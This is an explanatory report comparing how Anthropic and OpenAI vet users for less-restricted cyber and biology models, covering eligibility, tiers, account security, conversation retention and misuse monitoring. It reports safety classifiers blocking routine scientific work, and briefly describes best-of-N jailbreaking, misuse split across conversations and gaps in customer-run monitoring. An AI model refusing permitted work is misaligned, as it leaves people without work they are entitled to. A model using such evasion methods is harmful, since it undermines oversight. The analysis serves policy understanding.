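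Past conduct is nearly as hard to check. A CVE credit shows that a firm found a real flaw and that the flaw became public, which usually means someone reported it, but it doesn't show how many other flaws the firm found and sold. Background checks cover a person's history directly, and Anthropic requires them for Red Team and Specialized Access, but the employer runs them and attests that it did.

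The CVE credit is also an easy way to qualify. A firm with one recent credit can skip all four of the proofs that Anthropic asks of smaller firms. A credit used to indicate unusual skill, but AI models now find flaws in large numbers. A dishonest firm could use a public or open-weight model to find a minor flaw in a neglected program, report it and satisfy the published list. It would still have to pass business verification, and Anthropic's reviewers might well notice that it had no clients. The rules would be stronger if a single credit counted only alongside evidence of real customers.

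### How OpenAI admits people

The rules OpenAI had in force at the end of November only partly meet the standard it set itself in April, which was to use objective, automated criteria.

Individuals start on a ChatGPT page called "Your eligibility". They need a paid plan and the required login protection before they can begin the identity check. Persona, an outside verification company, then examines an identity document and a camera image. Applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region. These conditions are objective, and a computer can test most of them.

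OpenAI reviews each request and warns that completing the setup steps does not guarantee approval. It weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does not explain what would count as evidence of that ability. The maintainer of a popular program presumably has more of it than a student, but neither can find out how much is enough. The setup steps for individuals include no place to submit a certificate or a list of past discoveries, though OpenAI may ask for more information during its review.

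For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the sequence:

1. The owner of a ChatGPT workspace or developer account applies for Daybreak Blue from inside the product. For Daybreak Red, the owner contacts the organisation's account representative at OpenAI.
2. If OpenAI asks for it, an administrator completes an intake form.
3. Persona may email the contact on that form to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, which does for companies what know-your-customer checks do for people.
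4. OpenAI runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks".
5. OpenAI confirms which tier, models, users and accounts it has approved.

OpenAI's intake form asks for much the same basic facts as Anthropic does. The Japanese version, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, has sections for the person applying, the organisation, its existing relationship with OpenAI and its planned security uses. After submitting the form, the applicant undergoes a check of government identification and basic business details. The first question in the English version, *Request Daybreak Access*, is whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. OpenAI acknowledges there that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

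OpenAI has a separate route for government applicants. Under the terms attached to the Japanese form, it can approve a government body for defensive work that supports an approved mission, a government network, or infrastructure that a government has verified as needing protection. Contractors and defence companies may also use this access, but only for that work. Anthropic, by contrast, treats a mainly military or intelligence clientele as a reason for caution. Both developers keep the final decision.

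At step 4, OpenAI's published criteria are less specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI says that Daybreak Red requires "stronger verification", but it publishes no list of accepted certificates, no minimum age for a company, no separate lists for different kinds of applicant and no general limit on the number of users. Its overview and onboarding guides give no target time for a decision. OpenAI's most recent overview says enterprises can apply for either tier inside the product, while the onboarding guide directs them to an account representative for Red.

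OpenAI argued for objective criteria, but Anthropic, which began by choosing its partners privately, now publishes more detailed ones. Automation partly explains this, because a computer can apply the same secret test to everyone, which makes the results consistent but not open to inspection. Secrecy also has some value, since a published checklist helps impostors prepare, but OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason. Honest applicants for Daybreak Red have to guess which evidence matters.

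### Blue, Red and the extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak Blue covers work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Approval for Blue does not include Red, and a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval for either.

OpenAI tightened its rules for individuals during the autumn. In August, it offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. By 21 November, it accepted applications for Red only from organisations, though it noted that some individuals might still have access as an exception. OpenAI's rule on this point now matches Anthropic's.

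OpenAI added another step for GPT-6 Cyber in November. All organisations with Daybreak Red can use the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for the new model, and OpenAI must first verify their security setup. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and said it would later extend access to all Red customers. OpenAI has described the technical conditions for using GPT-6 Cyber, but not how it decides which Red customers become eligible first.

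Since the programme began, OpenAI has used its own discretion to decide who gets its most permissive models. The February pilot had an invitation-only route. In April users could "express interest" in higher tiers, and in May OpenAI promised "stronger verification" for GPT-5.5-Cyber without defining it. The principle of objective criteria has shaped the rules for broader access much more than those for the most permissive models.

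Blue approval also has less effect on newer models. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several earlier models. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, Blue users get reduced refusals only inside an organisation with Red approval, which an individual can't obtain. Anthropic gives Defense users its newest Mythos model, but Defense Access isn't necessarily more permissive overall, because each company decides separately which requests to block.

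### Two applicants

Ines, a hypothetical bug hunter, looks for flaws in web software and earns her living from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. She has a passport and a public profile with 40 accepted reports, but no company.

At Anthropic, Ines applies as an individual on a paid plan. She shows her passport, takes a selfie, describes her work and links to her profile. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Her bounty research counts as internal use under Anthropic's rules if she works independently and follows each bounty programme's rules, so she needs no second approval. Defense Access should let her analyse a suspicious program or check that a flaw is real.

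She runs into difficulty when a company doubts that a flaw is serious and wants a working exploit. Validating a vulnerability falls under Defense Access, but developing exploits falls under Red Team Access, and the published descriptions do not show exactly where validation ends and exploit development begins. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work.

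Ines could register a company. On paper, a one-person testing company meets Anthropic's criteria for established firms if it has a recent CVE credit in its own name. Her personal credits might not count, because Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's. Without a credit in the company's name, she would need a second tester with a certificate and would have to wait until the company was a year old. She would also have to meet the tier's security requirements, which Anthropic wrote with larger organisations in mind, and the reviewers could still refuse her.

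At OpenAI, Ines sets up the required login protection and verifies her identity through Persona. She does not know how long the review will take or whether her 40 reports will count. Daybreak Red is closed to her, but if she gets Daybreak Blue, she can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. Blue may not help her with an exploit either, because in OpenAI's August test it barely increased the share of advanced attack requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed.

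The second applicant is a hypothetical testing firm that is three years old and has five employees. Two of its testers hold the OSCP certificate, and it has a website and several satisfied clients, but it has no accreditation or CVE credit.

The firm meets all four of Anthropic's requirements for smaller firms. Its administrator applies from an Enterprise or developer account, because a Team plan allows only Defense Access. The administrator supplies the company's details and a redacted report from a recent test, and attests to the security controls, including background checks. The firm can probably use Defense Access within days. Red Team Access should take two weeks but may take longer. If one of the certified testers resigned before the firm applied, it would no longer meet the requirements.

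That approval does not yet cover paid work for clients, which needs a separate application as a "managed service". In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished results that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before applying, the two target times add up to three weeks. If it serves clients before the second approval, it would break the terms and could lose its place.

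The same penetration-testing firm faces a more basic problem with OpenAI, whose rules don't settle whether ordinary client work is allowed under Red. OpenAI allows work on systems that users don't own if they have authorisation, which covers testing a client's system with explicit permission. But Daybreak is for internal use, and OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", which is exactly what the firm sells. OpenAI refers companies with outside customers to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. The firm should get a written answer from OpenAI before it applies.

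The firm has a clear route to Anthropic's attack tier and the bug hunter has almost none, even if both are honest and skilled. Organisations are easier to verify and have more to lose. But they also concentrate risk, because one approval can cover 75 people, while an individual account covers one person whose identity the developer has checked directly.

### What applicants have reported

Few applicants have written publicly about the process. People tend to post when it goes unusually well or badly, so the anecdotes below can't show how often either company refuses honest applicants.

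Sebastian van de Meer runs a German technical blog and reports vulnerabilities to the operators of affected systems. In September a classifier interrupted a coding session that had no offensive purpose and switched the work to a weaker model. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes applying the same day for access to Anthropic's older single tier, with a photo identity document, a short form and links to the blog and public profiles. Access apparently came through within a day.

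That approval included work that individuals can no longer apply to do on newer models. The portal offered van de Meer basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work under the old tier. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to another applicant on 2 September, allows the same three uses, but only for the work the applicant had described and on one account. In October Anthropic moved penetration testing and red teaming to an organisation-only tier. Existing members kept their access to the older models on the old terms, so a new applicant with the same record now receives less access than they did.

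OpenAI applicants have reported failing verification without being told why. One wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on the company's user forum, that they had held access since April through a work email address that could not support the new login protection. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account. After the person created one and finished the Persona check, OpenAI told them that it either could not verify their identity or considered the account ineligible, without saying which.

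Another user in the thread recorded the network traffic during a verification attempt. OpenAI's system listed the account and plan as eligible before and after the check, but changed the verification status to "failed". The user then asked support whether that status matched the result Persona had returned. By the user's account, several agents replied that they could not override the decision, give reasons or offer a retry or an appeal, none of which the user had requested. The recording doesn't show whether the two matched, because the camera check took place on a phone and Persona's final result wasn't captured.

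These complaints fit OpenAI's published policy. OpenAI states that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, and applicants can retry only if the system offers another attempt. Anthropic lets any refused applicant reapply after a week, so someone with a blurred photograph or a missing document can easily fix the problem.

OpenAI has also disclosed a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, apologised, and told their owners to apply again under the current requirements, without promising to readmit them. It did not say how many people lost access or what the fault was. Since the owners had to be verified again, at least some of the original approvals may have relied on faulty identity checks.

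## What admitted users must accept

A background check reflects an applicant's situation only at the time it is done. Afterwards, a criminal may take over the account, the team may start using the model for other work, a user may hide an attack among innocent requests, or a company may pass its access on to unvetted people. Anthropic and OpenAI attach conditions to approval that address each of these risks.

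### Stolen accounts

In the worked example on vetting, better login security prevented more misuse than stricter background checks. A criminal can get into an approved account by tricking its owner into logging in on a fake website, or by copying an API key. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with its requests in place of a login. Programmers sometimes leave keys in published code by accident, and anyone who finds one can use the account until the owner cancels the key.

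Anthropic limits the damage from stolen keys by currently requiring organisations with Defense Access to replace them at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment therefore stays usable for three and a half days on average. On 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys in that tier. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own cloud system and receives a temporary credential.

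The same deadline applies to phishing-resistant login. An ordinary login code gives limited protection because a fake website can capture it and pass it on to the real one. A hardware key responds only to the real site's address, so a fake site receives nothing it can pass on.

| | Defense Access until 15 December | Defense Access from 15 December | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
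| Login | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys in Anthropic's developer console | Must expire within seven days | Not allowed | Turned off | Turned off |
| Accounts and devices | No further rule | No further rule | Company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices | The same, with managed devices and malware protection |
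| Other controls | None listed | None listed | Outbound network controls, background checks | The same |

The device rules matter because a secure login cannot stop malware on a laptop from taking over a session the user has already opened. Outbound network controls limit where a company's computers can send data, which makes it harder for an intruder to steal the results. Defense Access has neither protection, although it also includes Claude Mythos 5.2.

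OpenAI is stricter with individuals. In August it announced that every individual Daybreak account would need a hardware security key from 1 September, and it later gave existing users until 1 October. Users must currently register two secure sign-in methods, including at least one physical FIDO2 key. Passkeys that are stored in software or sync between devices don't count. Enrolment signs the user out everywhere and turns off passwords, emailed and texted codes, and ordinary recovery by email. This prevents a thief who controls the user's inbox from resetting the account, but a user who loses every key and recovery code may never get back in.

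OpenAI requires organisations to use single sign-on for all use of Daybreak Red, so employees log in through their employer's system. By default, it also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has listed in advance. A stolen API key is therefore useless unless the thief can also send requests through the customer's network.

### Drift in purpose

A company can misuse its approval without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a bank obtains Red Team Access for eight testers, and a year later its ordinary programmers are using the same permissions because the model refuses fewer of their requests. Nobody assessed the programmers or their work, and each of their accounts gives criminals another one they could steal.

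Anthropic tries to prevent this with workspaces, which are separately controlled parts of a customer's account. In the developer console, an administrator must assign the loosened safeguards to a non-default workspace and add only the people who need them. Anthropic advises a company with several tiers to give each person the lowest one that covers their work, and none to staff who do no security work. Limits of 75 and 25 users on the higher tiers keep them from growing unnoticed.

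OpenAI uses similar controls, which are off by default. An owner has to enable Daybreak for particular projects or staff roles, and people who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT account must also switch it on before making a request. On earlier models, a program that didn't specify a tier received the most permissive one available to it. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards unless the program specifies another tier, so a routine script no longer runs with looser safeguards by accident.

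These controls limit who can use the model, but not which systems they use it on. A tester hired to attack a client's billing server might find a password there that also opens the personnel system. Using it might be useful, but the contract doesn't cover the personnel system. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which every Daybreak user must accept, treats work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse, even without malicious intent. For in-house and government red teams, Anthropic has only the confirmation in their application that someone approves each test. Neither company normally sees the contract or the approval.

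Customers can set some technical limits on which systems are targeted. OpenAI advises users to run security work in isolated environments away from the open internet, and to use permission profiles that restrict which systems an AI agent can access. It also encourages Codex users to turn on auto-review, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. This could stop both careless testers and agents that act outside their task. But OpenAI presents these measures as good practice, and customers can ignore them without breaking an admission rule.

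### Hidden misuse and stored conversations

A single request often reveals little about a user's purpose. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look like a clumsy question on its own. Stolen accounts are also easier to spot over time, because the thief tends to behave differently from the owner.

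A developer can see such patterns only if it keeps the conversations. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has stored users' conversations with its strongest models for at least 30 days. Automated systems search them for signs of misuse, and a small group of approved employees can read the ones the systems flag. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years. The rule also covers the public Fable models. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must accept retention even if they use only Opus or Sonnet models, which the general policy does not cover.

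This retention rule conflicts with zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests and answers. With zero retention, the developer can still check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. Many businesses had negotiated such arrangements before June. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* now provide that retention for these models overrides those arrangements, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers at the time that they could not opt out. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

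Anthropic has since made exceptions. An organisation that holds an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the Cyber Verification Program with zero data retention, but only for internal work. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that can't yet support human review of flagged conversations, Anthropic currently admits only organisations with an exemption. Some customers also have temporary permission to use the Fable models without retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that the company can change or withdraw this permission, for example after misuse, and that real-time safeguards still check requests.

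### The confidentiality objection

Most businesses worry that retention will expose their trade secrets or customer data. CX Today reports that Microsoft effectively restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 in June while its lawyers studied the new rule. Security teams' conversations may also contain working exploits for unfixed flaws, along with the exact lines of code. Someone who stole the logs of a trusted-access programme would have a list of ways into many important organisations. A penetration tester's logs also describe the weaknesses of clients, who may never have agreed to let a third company store that information.

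Deleting logs after 30 days only partly addresses this concern, because the typical fix in Lbath and colleagues' sample took more than three months. If a company finds flaws at a steady rate and takes 100 days to fix each one, the logs will contain about 30% of its unfixed flaws at any time. The share would be higher if staff discussed a flaw with the model again while fixing it, as they probably would.

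Anthropic replies first that, by default, none of its staff can read stored conversations, and that when a reviewer opens one, Anthropic records the access in a log the reviewer cannot alter. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and see records of who had access, so they can check some of this themselves. These measures make casual snooping by employees harder, but one company still holds a large collection of sensitive material.

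Anthropic announced its second reply in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated tools search a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to build cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Any alert goes to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customers can choose customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but the cloud provider bills for storage. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and hoped to make it broadly available in the autumn, but it was still not generally available at the start of December.

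OpenAI had previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. By default, OpenAI keeps API conversations for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and customers need its approval for zero data retention. Admission to Daybreak doesn't include that approval. Customers who have it and want to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API generally must also set up Private Safety Processing. The system's automated tools examine related conversations together and send OpenAI only a limited signal, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

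| | Anthropic's standard retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this option | In storage the customer controls |
| Who investigates an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to act on the account |
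| What the developer's staff can see | Flagged conversations | No human review by Anthropic required | The type and severity of the alert |

Anthropic's new system should work well when a criminal steals an account from an honest company, because the company's staff know what their colleagues normally do and have good reason to investigate. But investigating takes staff time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a customer that takes over the alerts has to employ people to read them.

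The system offers much less protection if the customer is a front for criminals, or if the culprit runs the security team, because the alert then goes to the people it is about. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the company would learn of such a case. OpenAI does receive a signal and can suspend the account. But in Daybreak Red, a serious alert about exploit development may describe work that OpenAI approved, and OpenAI can't tell whether it does without seeing the conversation.

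OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff can then read conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first. This protects honest companies from secret monitoring, but it also gives a customer who is misusing a model time to stop before the monitoring begins.

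### Passing access on to customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved firms share the model's results with customers, but the firms must keep control of the model. Vetting would mean little if unvetted customers could type in their own requests. The developers still allow work for customers because many organisations, such as hospitals and small manufacturers, buy their security from outside firms, and a ban would shut them out.

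| What the firm sells | What its customer receives | Anthropic's rule | OpenAI's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service: the firm's staff operate the model | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Allowed with separate approval | Managed service, with the partner's trained staff at the keyboard |
| Constrained product: software for defensive work, built on the model | The product's output, with no way to direct the model or see its raw answers | Allowed with separate approval, for Defense Access only and with data retention on | Product integration, with limited workflows and selected outputs |
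| Unconstrained product: any other product for customers, such as one that accepts prompts | Possibly direct use of the model | Not yet available | Not among the two kinds of partnership |

Anthropic approves each service or product separately. For each one, the admitted firm must explain how it works and who operates the model, name a security contact, and have a company officer sign off. The firm must also keep ordinary customer traffic in a different workspace from its approved internal work. Under the retention rule for constrained products, Anthropic may store the data of a hospital that buys one, even though the hospital has no dealings with Anthropic.

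OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members to resell access, build it into a product or relay requests for outsiders. It directs firms that want to use the access to serve customers to its partner programme. These firms submit an expression of interest, and OpenAI contacts those whose plans suit it. Those firms build and test their services with OpenAI's engineers before launch. Akamai, which sells network security to other companies, is one partner. OpenAI gives applicants no timetable and publishes less about its requirements than Anthropic does.

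In practice, a managed service can differ little from resale. An employee could paste a client's prompts into Claude, glance at the answers and send them back. Anthropic would see requests from an approved user in an approved workspace, much as it would if the employee had designed the whole test. The distinction depends on whether the firm's staff exercise some judgement, which a developer can't measure from the traffic.

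### Prohibited uses

Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and lists no exception for a client's consent. An admitted user therefore may not use the model to flood a retailer's website with traffic as a test, even if the retailer authorises it.

A ban on developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, may or may not be technically enforced. According to the approval email reproduced in Fintable (2026), sent to a member of the older, single-tier programme, requests to develop ransomware would stay blocked whatever the member's status. Another approved researcher, Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, judged the control more of a suggestion than a hard barrier. That is one person's experience of earlier models, so it is weak evidence about the present tiers, but applicants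 have no published figures to settle the matter.

OpenAI defines abuse more by whether the user has permission than by the technique used. Under its policy, abuse includes compromising the secrecy, integrity or availability of an information system, as well as dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. The techniques it blocks have changed with the models. In May, OpenAI told members that its safeguards would continue to block credential theft and methods of avoiding detection. By August, it was showing GPT-5.6-Cyber giving Red users the tool for decrypting Chrome's cookies.

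### What the developers can check

Some of these conditions work because a computer refuses access when a customer breaks them. For others, the developer has only the organisation's word.

| Failure | What the developer's systems can check | What the developer relies on the organisation for |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts | Whether API keys expire or are off, an individual's hardware key, the network address of a request | Secure devices, malware protection, outbound network controls |
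| Drift in purpose | Which workspace or project has access, how many people are in it | That users belong to the named team, that staff have passed background checks, that someone authorised each test |
| Hidden misuse | Whether retention or private monitoring is on, whether traffic matches known patterns of abuse | Investigation of alerts, when the customer keeps the conversations |
| Passing access on | Whether a request comes from an approved account | That no customer directs the model, that staff review the results |

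When an organisation's employees log in through single sign-on, the developer learns that the employer's system accepted them, but not necessarily how carefully it checked them. In May, OpenAI allowed organisations to attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant instead of using OpenAI's own account protection. Anthropic also asks organisations to attest that their single sign-on is phishing-resistant. For Red Team and Specialized Access, it asks them to attest that they replace API keys every seven days, although its console requires those keys to be turned off. The attestation may be meant for keys that the organisation uses elsewhere.

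An attestation has some value because a company has to look at its own controls before signing, and a false statement gives the developer a reason to remove the company from the programme. In-house red teams may also submit an outside security audit. But an attestation can't protect a company that is mistaken about its own defences, and the developer may discover the mistake only after a break-in.

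### How access is narrowed or withdrawn

Some losses of access are automatic and easily reversed. A workspace in Anthropic's console stays inactive until it meets the technical requirements, and a suspension for exceeding a seat limit ends once an administrator removes enough people.

Other losses depend on the developer's judgement. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without approval is an explicit ground for removal. The company's general contract also lets it suspend or end a programme, or one customer's place in it, with only as much notice as the programme's own terms provide, which may be none, so a member could lose access without having done anything wrong.

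The email that Fintable reproduced describes a simpler remedy for a single mistaken block. The member confirms that they are using the approved account and that the work falls within their approval, then reports the block through a form for Anthropic's staff to review.

OpenAI customers with zero data retention face a harder choice when they contest a decision, which they can do only with OpenAI. The company has no copy of their conversations, so it invites them to share evidence that the activity was legitimate. To get its account back, a penetration-testing firm might have to disclose a client's unfixed flaws, information it had set up private storage to protect.

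## Vetted access to biology capabilities

A head start is valuable in cybersecurity because vendors can repair software quickly, but biology has no equally quick remedy. If a laboratory learns how a virus might become more dangerous, somebody still has to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and distribute it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works on vaccines against epidemics, has a plan to speed this up, called the 100 Days Mission.

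Early access therefore gives biological defenders less of an advantage, and a single mistake could do far more harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5, its public model, with almost all biology requests blocked because of the risk of catastrophe.

In other ways, access should be easier to control in biology than in cybersecurity. Penetration testers routinely need working exploits, but very few biologists need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Those who do mostly work in institutions with biosafety committees, so a developer can ask applicants for an institutional affiliation and rely partly on the institution's checks.

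Few people need the most dangerous biological knowledge, but many need closely related knowledge. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic counts virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, which includes much of ordinary drug development.

Institutional review also has gaps. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main US biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that take grants from the National Institutes of Health. Much of the private sector follows only voluntary commitments. A hostile state could also apply through a real institute with real scientists. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons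 programmes.

### Which requests need vetting

Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, borderline but very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked nearly all requests in the first three groups and some in the fourth. When a classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology.

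On 7 August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The change mainly helped clinicians and people who ask about symptoms, test results or coursework. Professional researchers gained much less, because the classifier still blocked dual-use work.

A better classifier can let through more harmless requests, but developers have to vet users to find out whether a virologist's question comes from a vaccine team.

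As the blocks have widened, more scientists have needed an exemption. In 2025 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company was trying to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse and would not block every possible bioweapon (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). A year later, Anthropic was blocking most professional biology on its best public model.

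Anthropic's risk assessment largely determines how wide those blocks are. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of the company's chemical and biological risk assessment, criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of these risks, although it gave outside groups a near-final model to examine for other dangers. An outside check could support either wider or narrower blocks.

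### OpenAI's four routes

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It then announced an exemption for institutions, described in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. In April 2026 it added a separate life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, for selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* gives the entry conditions.

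Rosalind Biodefense followed six weeks later. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reported the launch on 29 May. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of the remaining route, which covers the company's general models.

| Route | Who may apply | What they receive | What stays blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
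| Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks |
| GPT-Rosalind preview | Institutions whose research has a clear public benefit | OpenAI's most capable life-science model | The access page lists no topics |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools, in any country | GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense, with help to launch | The announcement lists no topics |
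| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose planned research fits their mission | General models for biology work | Any use outside the approved application |

The last route permits a broad range of work, including vaccine and drug development, genomics, laboratory support, regulatory work and supervised teaching. But an organisation may do only the work it described in its application, and it must tell OpenAI if those details change.

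Organisations applying for this route confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats (such as regular reviews of who has access) and a named person who watches for those threats. They promise to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. The emphasis on insiders makes sense because a malicious scientist with a genuine post would pass any identity check. OpenAI still has to take the organisations' word for most of this, as it does in cybersecurity.

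OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes what some of the first participants do. Fourth Eon Biosecurity builds software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with simulation and experiments to design possible treatments. CEPI's work includes vaccines for the current Ebola outbreak. OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions.

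Much of this work does not require designing a pathogen, so a biology programme can help many defenders while still blocking the most dangerous answers. The exceptions are projects that study threats directly. For example, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind partly to characterise emerging biological threats.

### Anthropic and the Mythos models

Anthropic was slower to open a route for biologists. It released Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, to a small group of vetted partners. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models. The company was setting up a life-science programme with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again to a small set of organisations.

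With Mythos 5.2, life scientists can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic calls "more permissive for biology-related work". This wording implies that some blocks remain. The program is separate from the three-tier cyber program described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so a drug company that wants to use the models both to test its own network and to design molecules needs two approvals.

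Data retention may put off some of these companies, since a drug company's conversations may describe compounds it has not yet patented. The 30-day storage rule for Mythos models applies to them too, and the temporary exception Anthropic announced for Mythos 5.2 covers only eligible cyber customers who already had zero data retention. Until Anthropic's customer-storage system is ready, these companies have to accept the 30-day storage or use another model.

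### Scientists who cannot apply

OpenAI admits individual security researchers to Daybreak Blue, but its routes to biology access are for organisations. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user who describes themselves as a virologist in Taiwan reports that the model refuses their research questions and that their university has no institutional account to apply through.

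OpenAI's form accepts organisations without an existing account, but the applicant needs authority to act for the organisation, sign OpenAI's legal terms and promise to cover certain claims against the company. A single researcher usually lacks that authority, though a university's lawyers could have it.

Another user, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, complains that since GPT-5.6 the safeguards have often blocked routine work such as debugging code and summarising papers. The user was notified that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access, but believed only US applicants could get it, although OpenAI accepts applications for Rosalind Biodefense from any country.

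Neither post establishes how common the problem is, and OpenAI has no easy way to confirm that the authors are scientists. The posts do show a drawback of relying on institutions. If a classifier wrongly blocks harmless code, the user may need a university's signature to get past the block.

### Specialised models and their training data

Unlike ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly from text, specialised biological models learn from data such as gene and protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict how a protein will behave or to design a new one. Structured access can work for these models too, but researchers often publish the weights so that others can build on their work. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot revoke that person's access.

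Developers can also control what the model learns. When the developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 then did poorly on some tasks about human viruses.

Some members of Bloomfield's team later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting sequences they had held back. This suggests that leaving data out of a model's original training gives limited protection if anyone can add it later, although predicting a sequence is far from making a working pathogen.

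Bloomfield and colleagues, who include researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, propose controls on newly produced data before AI developers can obtain it. Their Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4. The numbering resembles that of laboratory safety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access | Added technical controls |
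|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
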